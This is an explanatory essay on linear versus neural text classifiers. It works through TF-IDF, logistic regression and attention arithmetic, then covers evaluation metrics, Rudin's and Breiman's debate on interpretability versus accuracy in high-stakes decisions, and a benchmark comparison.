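# Linear and neural text classifiers: accuracy, interpretability, compute cost and the choice for high-stakes decisions

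## How linear and neural text classifiers reach a decision

Text classification assigns a document to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters use it to sort email, law firms to find documents relevant to a lawsuit, hospitals to identify at-risk patients from medical notes, and social media companies to detect abuse. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a chapter of a widely used textbook on language processing, describes the most common way to build a classifier. People label example texts with the right category, and a learning algorithm uses them to derive a rule that also works on new texts.

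A linear text model scores a text by multiplying the learned weight of each word or phrase by how strongly it occurs in the text, then adding the results. A neural text model passes the text through a transformer, a network with millions or billions of learned numbers, already trained on a large body of writing. Neural models are usually more accurate, by a margin that varies widely between tasks, but nobody can follow their arithmetic as they can a sum of word weights. This hardly matters for sorting support tickets, but it matters more in a high-stakes task, meaning a classification whose errors can harm a person's health, liberty, livelihood or legal rights.

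### From words to numbers

Both kinds of model work on numbers, so the text has to be converted to numbers first. The simplest method, the bag of words, lists every word in the training texts and describes each text by how often each listed word occurs in it. This discards word order and grammar. Suppose a hospital wants to separate complaints from other patient comments and starts with three comments: "good care, good staff", "bad care" and "care not bad". In alphabetical order, the vocabulary is bad, care, good, not, staff. The first comment becomes (0, 1, 2, 0, 1), the second (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the third (1, 1, 0, 1, 0).

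Real vocabularies are far larger. According to *Feature extraction*, a page in the manual of the popular machine learning library scikit-learn, 10,000 short texts such as emails contain around 100,000 different words in total, and each text uses 100 to 1,000 of them. More than 99% of the table is therefore typically zeros. A word that did not occur in training has no column, so a comment containing only new words becomes a row of zeros.

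Raw counts give too much influence to words that turn up everywhere. The usual remedy is TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency, which makes words count for more when they are rare in the collection. By default scikit-learn multiplies each count by

idf(t) = ln[(1 + n) / (1 + df(t))] + 1

where n is the number of texts and df(t) the number of texts that contain the word t. "Care" occurs in all three comments, so its factor is ln(4/4) + 1 = 1. "Bad" occurs in two and gets ln(4/3) + 1 = 1.29; the other three words occur in one comment each and get 1.69. The library then divides each row by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares), so that long comments do not outweigh short ones. For "care not bad" the raw values are 1.29, 1 and 1.69, the length is 2.35, and the division gives the last row below.

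| Comment | bad | care | good | not | staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good care, good staff | 0 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.43 |
| bad care | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| care not bad | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

*Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses another version of the formula, the base-10 logarithm of n/df(t) with nothing added, so a word that occurs in every text gets a factor of zero. In Shakespeare's 37 plays, "Romeo", which occurs in one play, gets 1.57, and "good", which occurs in all of them, gets 0. Under this version, "care" would have a value of 0 in the hospital's table. To interpret a model's weights, a reader therefore has to know which formula produced the values that the weights multiply.

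### Adding up the evidence

Logistic regression is the standard example of a linear classifier. It multiplies each value x in the row by a learned weight w, adds the products, and adds one more learned number, the bias b:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A word with a positive weight is evidence for the class, and a word with a negative weight is evidence against it. The score z can be any number, so the model turns it into a probability with the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12.

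Suppose the hospital's model has a bias of −0.5 and these weights: bad 3.0, care 0.2, good −2.5, not 1.0, staff 0.3. (The values are invented for the arithmetic.) For "care not bad" the score is

z = −0.5 + (3.0 × 0.55) + (0.2 × 0.43) + (1.0 × 0.72) = 1.96

and σ(1.96) is 0.88. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, the model files the comment as a complaint. This is a mistake, and the sum shows where it came from: "bad" contributed 1.65 of the score, and "not", which to any English speaker reverses "bad", pushed the score higher still. Weights are harder to read when there are tens of thousands of them and the words overlap in meaning, but the arithmetic stays this simple.

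The weights are learned in training. In the procedure that Jurafsky and Martin set out, all of them start at zero. After each labelled text, the algorithm moves every weight by a small step in proportion to both the gap between the predicted probability and the true label (1 or 0) and the value of the word in that text. With zero weights, the model gives "bad care" a probability of 0.5, but the true label is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight of "bad" rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.79, or about 0.04. The weight of "care" also rises, by about 0.03, because the word appears in the same text. Comments that praise the care will later lower that weight. The error measure that this procedure reduces has a single lowest point, which training can reach from any starting weights. This is not guaranteed for multi-layer neural networks.

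A perfect fit to the training texts is undesirable, though, because if a word happens to occur only in complaints, perhaps the name of a ward, the algorithm will give it a very large weight. Developers counter this by penalizing large weights. One such penalty, L1, sets many weights to exactly zero, which leaves a shorter list to inspect.

A linear support vector machine computes the same kind of weighted sum, but it is trained to find the weights that leave the widest gap between the two classes. It decides by the sign of the score and does not produce a probability. For tasks with more than two categories, *Linear Classifier* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the common method of learning a separate set of weights for each category against all the rest, then choosing the category with the highest score.

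### What a bag of words loses

The texts "not bad, good" and "not good, bad" have opposite meanings but the same bag of words, since each contains "not", "bad" and "good" once. A model whose input is a bag of words must therefore give them the same score, whatever its weights or training data. *A Primer on Neural Networks for NLP* (Goldberg, 2016) illustrates this with "it was not good, it was actually quite bad" and the same sentence with "good" and "bad" swapped. *Automatic Coding for Neonatal Jaundice From Free Text Data Using Ensemble Methods* (2018) gives a medical example, a note that reads "negative for cancer, positive for flu", which has the same bag as a note with the two diseases swapped. The study still used a bag of words, to keep the representation simple. A bag of words also loses who did what to whom. *Vector representations of text data in deep learning* (2019) gives the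 example "The Allies defeated the Axis", which has the same bag as "The Axis defeated the Allies".

Adding bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words, is an easy way to recover some of the lost word order. The model has a column for each bigram alongside the columns for single words. "Not bad, good" then contains "not bad" and "bad good", while "not good, bad" contains "not good" and "good bad". The hospital's model could learn a strongly negative weight for "not bad" and get its third comment right. It would remain as readable as before, since a person can look up a phrase in the text. scikit-learn gives the example of "This is the first document." and "Is this the first document?", which a model can tell apart only by their bigrams.

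Adding bigrams makes the table larger, from 9 columns to 21 in that four-sentence demonstration. Bigrams still miss the link between words that are not adjacent, such as "not" and "bad" in "not at all bad". Including phrases of up to four words would capture this example, but it produces an enormous number of columns, most for phrases too rare for the algorithm to learn a useful weight.

Even with more columns, the model can't use the similarity between phrases. As Goldberg notes, "quite good" and "very good" are unrelated features, so the model learns nothing about one from examples of the other. The same is true of single words. *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024) gives the example of "cake", which in a bag of words is exactly as different from "cookie" as it is from "court". If every labelled complaint about rude staff used the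 word "rude", the word "discourteous" in a new comment would not affect its score.

### Inside a transformer

Neural models instead represent each word or text as an embedding, a list of a few hundred or thousand numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. "Rude" and "discourteous" therefore have similar embeddings before the hospital has labelled any comments. No single number in an embedding has a fixed meaning for a reader.

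The transformer, which *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models, builds on these lists. To process "care not bad", software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each. It adds information about each token's position to preserve word order. The three lists of numbers then pass through a stack of layers, commonly a dozen in a small model and many more in a large one.

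The main operation in each layer is attention. For every token the network computes three new lists, the query, the key and the value, by multiplying the token's current list by three learned tables of numbers. In the equations that course slides from UMass reprint from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, the match between token i and token j is

score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

where qᵢ is the query of the first, kⱼ the key of the second and d the length of the key. A function called softmax turns a token's scores into positive fractions that add up to 1, and the token's new list is the average of all the values, weighted by those fractions. Say that "bad" has scores of 0.2 with "care", 2.0 with "not" and 1.3 with itself. Softmax converts these to 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30, so more than half of what now stands for "bad" comes from "not". In "bad care" there is no "not" to mix in, and the same word comes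 out as a different list of numbers. Distance is no obstacle either: the calculation is the same if "at all" stands in between.

Attention moves information from one token to another, and the feedforward step that follows transforms each token's list separately (Rose-Hulman lecture slides, 2025). The network adds the results to the running lists and passes the updated lists to the next layer. Real models run several attention calculations in parallel in every layer, each with its own learned tables.

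In its last step, the network multiplies a final list of numbers by weights, adds a bias and converts the result into probabilities. This is the same calculation as logistic regression, and Jurafsky and Martin remark that one can view a whole neural network as logistic regression classifiers stacked on top of each other. The two families share this last step but differ in its inputs. The linear text model uses the words' TF-IDF values, while the transformer uses several hundred numbers, each of which depends on every word in the text through all the layers below.

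### Four ways to classify with a pretrained network

Developers use such a network in several ways, which differ in cost, in how much labelled data they need and in what people can check afterwards.

The best-established way to build a neural text classifier is to fine-tune an encoder, a fairly small network that produces embeddings rather than text. The best-known encoder is BERT. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Masked Language Models* that BERT was pretrained by hiding words in sentences and adjusting the network until it could fill them in from the words on both sides. To turn it into a classifier, developers add an output layer for their categories and continue training on labelled examples. Roszczyk, Tecza and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Processing Models for Robust Document Categorization* that this takes much less computation than training a network from scratch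 and usually works with a moderate number of examples. Lin and colleagues point out that BERT processes only the first 512 tokens by default, so the later pages of a court judgment don't affect its label unless the developer splits the document into pieces.

Fine-tuning a large language model works the same way but starts with a much larger network, pretrained to predict the next word. The developer can again attach an output layer, or train the model to produce the category name as its next word.

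Zero-shot classification uses no labelled examples. The user gives the model a comment and an instruction, such as to label the comment as a complaint or not, and the model generates the label as text. The wording of the instruction takes the place of training, and the network does not change. Jurafsky and Martin warn that language models often hallucinate and may be unable to explain why they chose a label. Zschache and Hartwig (2025), in *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, used this method at the German Environment Agency to sort public submissions about where to store nuclear waste into 14 topics. Their language models were not trained for this task, while their logistic regression models were trained on 189 labelled submissions.

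One of those logistic regression models uses the remaining method, a linear model on top of an embedding. A pretrained network turns each text into a single list of numbers, and logistic regression learns one weight for each position in the list. Training is quick and leaves the network unchanged. The formula is the one the hospital used above.

This last kind of model is harder to interpret than a bag of words, although both are linear. The weight of 3.0 in the hospital's model belonged to "bad", which anybody can look for in the comment. If position 217 of an embedding has a weight of 1.3, that weight can't be matched to a particular word, because the network computed the value at that position from the whole comment at once. Rotating all the embeddings and the weights in the same way would change the individual weights but leave every score the same, so no single weight shows what the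 model has learned.

Ordinary word features can also end up without names. Feature hashing, available in scikit-learn, uses a formula to assign words to columns and keeps no record of which word went where. An analyst with a word list can rerun the formula to recover most of the names, but this isn't possible with an embedding because its columns never corresponded to individual words.

### Interpretability, explanation and audit

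Jurafsky and Martin say that interpretability is hard to define strictly, and people use the word for several different things. In the strict sense, a model is interpretable if a person can follow its own calculation from input to decision. The hospital's word-weight model meets this definition because a patient who disputes the label on "care not bad" can redo the sum with a calculator.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a prediction produced afterwards, by a separate method or by the model itself. One method deletes each word of a comment in turn and identifies which deletion lowers the probability of "complaint" the most. Alternatively, the user prompts a language model to explain its prediction, and it generates, for example, a sentence about poor treatment on the ward.

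Such an account is faithful if it reports what drove the prediction, whether or not it sounds convincing. If the language model would have returned "complaint" for any comment written in capital letters, the sentence about poor treatment is unfaithful, however well it fits the comment. Correct labels on a few test cases do not show how a model reached them. Mueller (2026), in *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II*, lecture slides from Boston University, shows a sentiment model that correctly labels "The movie was great" positive and "I hated it" negative. The model uses a short list of keywords and labels everything else positive, so it would also label "Dreadful from start to finish" positive.

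In an audit, someone other than the builder checks what a model relies on, how it errs and whom its errors affect. Some audits don't require access to the model's internals. Jurafsky and Martin describe one from 2018, in which Kiritchenko and Mohammad gave about 200 sentiment systems pairs of sentences that differed only in a first name, such as Shaniqua and Stephanie. Most of the systems assigned lower sentiment to the sentences with African American names.

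### Measuring errors

Accuracy, the share of texts a classifier labels correctly, is nearly useless as a measure for rare categories. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a pie company looking for the 100 tweets about its pies among a million. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of them.

Precision and recall avoid this. Precision is the share of the texts labelled as a class that really belong to it; recall is the share of the texts belonging to the class that the classifier found. The same chapter has an example with three kinds of email:

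| | truly urgent | truly normal | truly spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| labelled urgent | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| labelled normal | 5 | 60 | 50 |
| labelled spam | 3 | 30 | 200 |

The classifier labelled 19 messages urgent and was right about 8, a precision of 42%. There were 16 urgent messages, so its recall is 50%. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which stays close to the lower of the two. On a scale of 0 to 100, F1 is 46 for urgent mail, 56 for normal mail and 83 for spam. Macro-F1 is the plain average of these, 61. Accuracy on the same table is higher, at 73, because most of the mail is spam and the classifier labels most spam correctly. Some studies instead report micro-F1, which pools all the decisions before computing the score. When every text has exactly one label, micro-F1 equals accuracy, and the big classes also dominate it.

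Macro-F1 weights small and large classes equally, so it suits tasks where the rare category is the important one. It does not account for the consequences of each error. A missed urgent message and a false alarm may have very different consequences, and the person running the classifier can adjust for this by moving the cut-off. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 in the hospital's model would catch more of the real complaints, but would also send more contented patients' comments to the complaints office.

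## The case for a readable model and the case for the most accurate one

Suppose the hospital has two classifiers that search clinical notes for patients at risk of suicide. Both raise the same number of false alarms, but the linear model finds 80% of the patients at risk and a fine-tuned network finds 85%. (The figures are invented.) If 400 patients are at risk, the network finds 340 and the linear model 320. Some researchers would ask whether a better model that is still readable could find the other 20, and how the network will perform on kinds of notes that nobody tested it on. Others would reply that being able to follow a model's arithmetic doesn't justify missing 20 more patients.

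### Rudin's argument

The best-known case for readable models is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), a preprint that the journal Nature Machine Intelligence published in 2019. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, writes about predictions in general, and most of her examples use tables of facts such as age and criminal record. Her argument has four steps:

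1. A post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box everywhere, so nobody can fully rely on it.
2. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because its calculation is the explanation.
3. In many high-stakes tasks, an interpretable model can be as accurate as a black box.
4. Anyone who proposes a black box for such a task should therefore have to show that no equally accurate interpretable model exists.

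She uses "black box" to mean either a function too complicated for a person to follow or one that its owner keeps secret. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, seems simple enough that a person could follow it if the company published it. A neural text model with public weights is a black box because it is too complicated to follow, even though anyone can download it.

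The claim about explanations rests on logic. If a simpler model used to explain a black box matched its output on every input, it could replace the black box. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong about the black box for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about it in one case out of ten, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

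That conclusion is too quick, because anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree on a particular case. Her stronger point is that two models can give the same output for different reasons. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race affected the model's predictions, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But COMPAS seems to depend on age in a way that a straight line can't capture. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) reports that the evidence for a separate effect of race disappears once an analysis allows for this. ProPublica's model therefore gave a misleading account of COMPAS even though it was readable.

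Some explanations describe what would have changed a single decision, rather than approximating the whole model. An example is "Without the sentence about a previous attempt, this note would have scored below the cut-off." This applies only to that note, and the hospital can check it by running the network again without the sentence. Rudin objects that a decision usually has several such explanations. A rejected borrower might have qualified with less debt and more savings, or with a better-paid job, and the lender doesn't know which would be easier for that person. Each explanation can still be true, but it is less useful when there are several.

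She also argues, on practical grounds, that a published formula lets users see what information the model never received. COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to add this themselves, but many may not know that. Similarly, a psychiatrist who knows that a patient has just lost a job can check whether a word-weight model has already counted the job loss.

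The evidence that readable models can be as accurate as less readable ones comes mainly from individual examples. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules did about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else.

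Another of her examples is a scoring system, a linear model with a few whole-number weights, that predicts arrest within three years of release. A person gets one point for having at least two earlier arrests, another for a longer record, one for an arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24, and loses a point for being 40 or older. Totals from −1 to 4 correspond to risks of 11.9%, 26.9%, 50.0%, 73.1%, 88.1% and 95.3%. These are the values of the logistic function at the whole numbers from −2 to 3, so the scoring system is a logistic regression with a bias of −1. A 22-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1%.

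An algorithm chose these weights by minimizing

(1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢzᵢ)) + λ × (number of weights that are not zero)

where zᵢ is the score of person i and yᵢ is +1 for people who were arrested and −1 for the rest. The first part measures error, and λ sets how much accuracy the analyst will give up to make the model one line shorter. Every weight must be a whole number from −10 to 10. This makes the search much harder than ordinary training, which can adjust weights in small steps.

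### Why a good simple model may exist

A few successes don't show that a simple model will do well on the next problem, but Rudin has a general reason to expect that it will. The reason comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who observed in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that one set of data often supports many different models of nearly equal accuracy. He named this after the film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same facts. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for a linear equation, and usually many of the resulting equations have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gives three such equations as an example, and only one variable appears in more than one of them.

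The Rashomon set is the collection of all models that are nearly as good as the best one:

R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε }

Here F is the family of models being considered, and ε is the loss of accuracy the analyst will accept. Rudin argues that a large set of good models probably includes one that people can read.

Having many equally accurate models doesn't guarantee that any of them is simple. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and got 32 different solutions with about the same error, but all 32 were neural networks. The argument also needs simple models that are close to the complicated ones. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains this condition geometrically, with models as points and similar models close together. If all the models within some distance of a good complicated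 model are also good, then any simple model within that distance is good too.

On this account, large Rashomon sets come from noise, meaning outcomes that the available information does not determine. For example, two patients may have identical notes, but only one returns to hospital within a month. No model given only the notes can predict both outcomes correctly. Noise also makes complicated models more likely to fit chance patterns in the training data and then do badly on new cases. Analysts therefore restrict themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of those perform about equally well.

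### Breiman, Hoadley and the price of simplicity

Breiman drew a different lesson from the Rashomon effect. He argued that if several formulas fit the data equally well but imply different explanations, a readable formula is weak evidence about the world. He divided statisticians into two cultures. By his estimate, 98% assumed a simple formula for how nature produces the data, fitted it, and drew conclusions from its weights. The other 2% treated nature's mechanism as unknown and judged a model by how well it predicted new cases. He described a study of university salaries that fitted a linear model with gender and 25 other variables. Gender had a statistically significant weight, and people accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination without asking whether a linear model suited the problem.

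Breiman's advice was to aim for accuracy first and try to understand the model afterwards. He liked decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions, and once explained one about court delays to a room of Colorado judges. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. A random forest, which lets many randomly varied trees vote, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. His comparison covered ten data sets, including these five:

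| Data set | Errors, single tree (%) | Errors, forest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, replied that he had not had to choose between a readable model and an accurate one, in an exchange that Rudin quotes at length. Hoadley had found that every model with between 27 and 36 characteristics of the borrower performed equally well on test data. Adding adjustments for particular groups of borrowers did not improve his main scorecard, which slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that Hoadley's method was an exception.

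Rudin thinks simple models are usually as accurate as black boxes. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Her team instead entered an additive model, which gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results. It won a prize, and the black boxes were no more accurate. She also argues that Breiman's comparison was unfair to simple models because his trees came from a 1984 method that chooses one question at a time, while modern algorithms search for the best small tree as a whole.

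Her account of noise fits part of Breiman's table. The forest barely helps with diabetes, which nobody can predict perfectly from eight measurements, but it removes almost three-quarters of the errors in recognizing letters, where the picture nearly always shows which letter it is. The glass data fit her account less well, since the error rate is high and the forest still helps a good deal. Other statisticians objected to Breiman's priorities altogether. *Remembering Leo Breiman* quotes one reply, that the whole point of science is to open black boxes. That matters more to a researcher who wants to understand suicide than to a hospital that needs to find patients quickly.

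### Does the argument carry over to text?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tables whose columns someone chose because they mattered. Rudin and Carlson write that most methods perform alike when the variables are meaningful by themselves, such as age or blood pressure, but that a neural network may be the better choice for raw data such as pixels or sound recordings. Words fall between the two. "Bad" means something to a reader, unlike a single pixel, but "not" can reverse its meaning, which doesn't happen with a patient's age.

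Rudin went further in 2025, saying that enormous neural networks now dominate language processing. She groups language with computer vision as problems without noise, in the sense that a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. The Rashomon argument is weak for such problems.

With text, a simple model may also fail to come close to the complicated one. No set of single-word weights can classify both "not bad, good" and "not good, bad" correctly, because they contain the same words. This is true however many good neural models there are, and using word pairs solves only part of the problem. Such sentences probably matter a lot in judging the tone of a review and less in separating contracts from invoices.

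Some text tasks are noisy, however. The same discharge note can precede a quick return to hospital or a full recovery, and two careful readers can disagree about whether a comment is toxic. By Rudin's reasoning, neural models should have a smaller advantage on such tasks. Some advantage may remain, because a network may still find information in the wording that a bag of words loses.

The closest example to text classification in her own work is a project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of cables going back to the 1880s. The complex methods she tried, boosting and support vector machines, did no better than logistic regression. The power company's engineers could also criticize the readable model, and their comments led to better data and predictions. But the comparison did not include pretrained transformers,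 which can use far more of what the dispatchers wrote.

The usual linear text model also differs from the models Rudin defends. She notes that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once, and the simple models she recommends fit on an index card, while a bag-of-words model with 50,000 weights would fill a book. The usual text model is also more rigid than the models she now favours. In her 2025 paper, she calls plain linear models too simple for most health and criminal justice problems because they force risk to change by the same amount with every year of age.

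Individual decisions can still be easy to explain when a model has many rules or weights. Rudin describes a lender with hundreds of rules for refusing a loan, any one of which is sufficient, so a rejected customer needs to see only the rule that applied. Likewise, a clinical note contains a few hundred different words, and a handful may account for most of its score. The patient's doctor can check how the word weights add up to that score, but understanding how the model treats all patients takes much more work.

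So for text, Rudin's argument supports a narrower conclusion than her paper's title suggests. Builders should try a good readable model and report how well it performs. Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter would ban a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well, and the milder would require sellers to publish the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. The hospital could not use either rule to decide what to do about the 20 patients, because its two models are not equally accurate.

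### When the error is the harm

Those who put accuracy first argue, especially in medical ethics, that people want an explanation mainly as assurance that a system works. Where the underlying causes are poorly understood, as in much of medicine, an explanation provides little assurance and careful testing provides more. They conclude that doctors should use whichever system performs best in tests, and only for the purpose the tests covered.

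Medical history partly supports this argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Treatments based on plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they thought this would stop the disease from returning, until clinical trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

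The comparison with drugs is limited because an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while the way doctors write notes varies between hospitals and changes whenever someone introduces a new template. A model can also score well on a test for the wrong reason. Rudin cites a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some images. The word described the machine rather than the lungs, but portable machines may be used more often for very sick patients, so this shortcut would have improved the network's score on more images from the same hospital. She argues that an interpretable model would have exposed the shortcut, and concedes that a post-hoc explanation would have too.

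Supporters of the most accurate model reply that it should be tested better, by trying it at several hospitals, comparing it with current practice, and testing it again after it is in use. Each of these tests takes time, and together they will still miss some errors. But someone reading a model can also miss errors, particularly when it has 50,000 weights.

Both sides can cite a well-known pneumonia study. Researchers trained several models to predict which patients would die, and the most accurate was a neural network. It rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average. In the data they did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed people. The researchers preferred a less accurate model whose weight for asthma they could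 see and correct. Defenders of accuracy answer that the network correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who needs that care. That is true, but someone has to notice that these are different questions, and seeing a weight with the wrong sign makes this easier.

Some philosophers defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in trusting an algorithm that reliably gives right answers, whether or not they understand it. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) defend a version of this view for astronomy, where nobody can travel to the object and check. But they argue that scientists should trust an opaque method only where other methods provide an independent check on its results. In a lawsuit, lawyers can check a classifier by reading a sample of the documents it rejected. A prediction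 of suicide risk is much harder to check, because the outcome may come months later or the hospital may prevent it.

Who acts on the output also matters. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical models is a problem to the extent that it stops the models from working on new patients or stops clinicians from using them to make good decisions. Blackman, in a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. On this view, the hospital could let the network refer notes to a psychiatrist but shouldn't let it discharge patients.

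### Is interpretability the right thing to ask for?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan goes further in *Against Interpretability* (2020) and questions whether there is a black box problem at all. She argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination, which there may be other ways to achieve. For example, a hospital worried that a classifier treats patients differently by ethnicity can change the names in the notes and see whether the scores change, whether or not the model is readable.

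She also separates the cause of a decision from its justification. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the essay, she compares explaining a network's inner workings to answering "why do you think so?" by describing your neurons. The point applies to linear models too. The sum in the hospital's complaints model shows that "bad" added 1.65 to the score of "care not bad", but not that this was a poor reason to call the comment a complaint.

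Rudin agrees that interpretability can have no all-purpose definition, though she thinks each field can work out its own. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020), however, proposes a general theory of interpretability. It also argues, separately, that neural networks are explainable, which gives little help to someone who wants to avoid them. Pedeferri notes that Krishnan herself does not claim to have a decisive case for dropping the concept of interpretability.

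Her advice to state the goal is useful, but it works better for some goals than for others. Someone has to think of changing the names before they can run that test, whereas reading the weights can reveal a problem that nobody was looking for, such as a large weight on the name of a ward. And if the goal is to let patients contest a decision, they need to know what counted against them, which again requires a calculation that somebody can follow.

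### Human judgment is opaque too

One argument for choosing the most accurate model is that hospitals already accept the judgment of psychiatrists, who can't fully explain their own thinking, so they shouldn't demand more of a network. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli and colleagues, argues that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes psychological research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who similarly think that algorithms bother us more than people do because we wrongly believe we understand how other people decide.

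Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects the argument, which it reduces to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise is easier to attack. Poor explanations from judges and doctors may be a reason to demand better ones from everybody, and there may also be reasons to ask more of machines. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends a double standard for certain kinds of situations. One practical difference is scale, since a single classifier can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that buys it, while psychiatrists tend to make different mistakes from one another.

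Even if this argument succeeds, it shows only that a network is no less transparent than a person. The hospital is choosing between a network and a linear model, and the linear model is more transparent than either the network or a person.

### The cost of making a model readable

Rudin accepts that readable models can take a lot of skilled work. Experts have to decide what counts as interpretable in their field and which features to use, and many organizations have no analysts trained to do this. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand before an algorithm helped him finish it. To detect chlorine in chemical compounds with a decision tree, Breiman first had to design 1,500 yes-or-no questions based on research into the compounds' spectra. The tree was 95% accurate.

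She answers that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. This is persuasive for a score that courts will use on thousands of defendants, but less so for a small clinic that would otherwise have no classifier. For text, an ordinary word-weight model is quick to build but too long for a doctor to keep in mind. A short enough model needs someone to turn free text into a few meaningful features, which is the expensive part.

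A third view is that a neural network could read each note and answer plain questions, such as whether the patient mentions a previous attempt, and a small linear model could add up the answers. People could check the answers and the weights, but they still couldn't see how the network reached each answer. Rudin describes a similar method for images. Her colleagues' network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical heads, throats and feathers from its training images and adding up the weighted similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on.

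Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. If neural models are only slightly more accurate on a task, or lose their lead when the text changes, the argument based on the 20 patients no longer applies and Rudin's rules decide the choice. If the lead is large and lasts, her side needs to show that reading a model prevents enough harm to make up for the lost accuracy. That depends on whether people who look at thousands of overlapping word weights find the model's mistakes, and whether explanations of a network are accurate enough to help people find them too. It also depends on how many of those mistakes an outside audit would catch without readable weights or explanations, and on what each kind of model costs to build and run.

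## How large the accuracy advantage is, and whether it lasts on unfamiliar text

The five-point gap between the hospital's two classifiers was invented. Gaps measured on real data range from zero to almost 30 points, depending on the task, the length of the texts, the number of labelled examples and how carefully the researchers set up each model. On unfamiliar text, the accuracy of both kinds of model can fall by far more than the gap between them.

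### Twelve methods on 22 datasets

Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, compared three traditional methods with nine neural ones on 22 public datasets. The traditional methods were logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, all using TF-IDF. The neural models were four smaller networks, including BERT and its improved version RoBERTa, and five open large language models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned every neural model on the labelled texts and tested all the methods by cross-validation. They split each dataset into ten parts, or five for the three largest datasets, and tested the models on each part in turn after training them on the others.

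Their summary puts the large language models about 7% ahead of the traditional methods on average, but the scores they publish for each dataset imply a larger lead. By those scores, Llama 3.1 averages 11.3 macro-F1 points more than logistic regression, and 10.7 more than whichever traditional method did best on each dataset. RoBERTa averages 8.0 points more than logistic regression, so most of the gain doesn't require a large language model. The spread around these averages is wide:

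| Dataset | Task | Average words | Logistic regression | RoBERTa | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | type of question | 10 | 68.7 | 95.5 | 96.1 |
| SST2 | opinion in film reviews | 19 | 79.1 | 93.2 | 96.5 |
| Yelp reviews | opinion in customer reviews | 132 | 94.9 | 97.9 | 99.4 |
| 20NG | topic of newsgroup posts | 96 | 89.4 | 86.8 | 90.4 |
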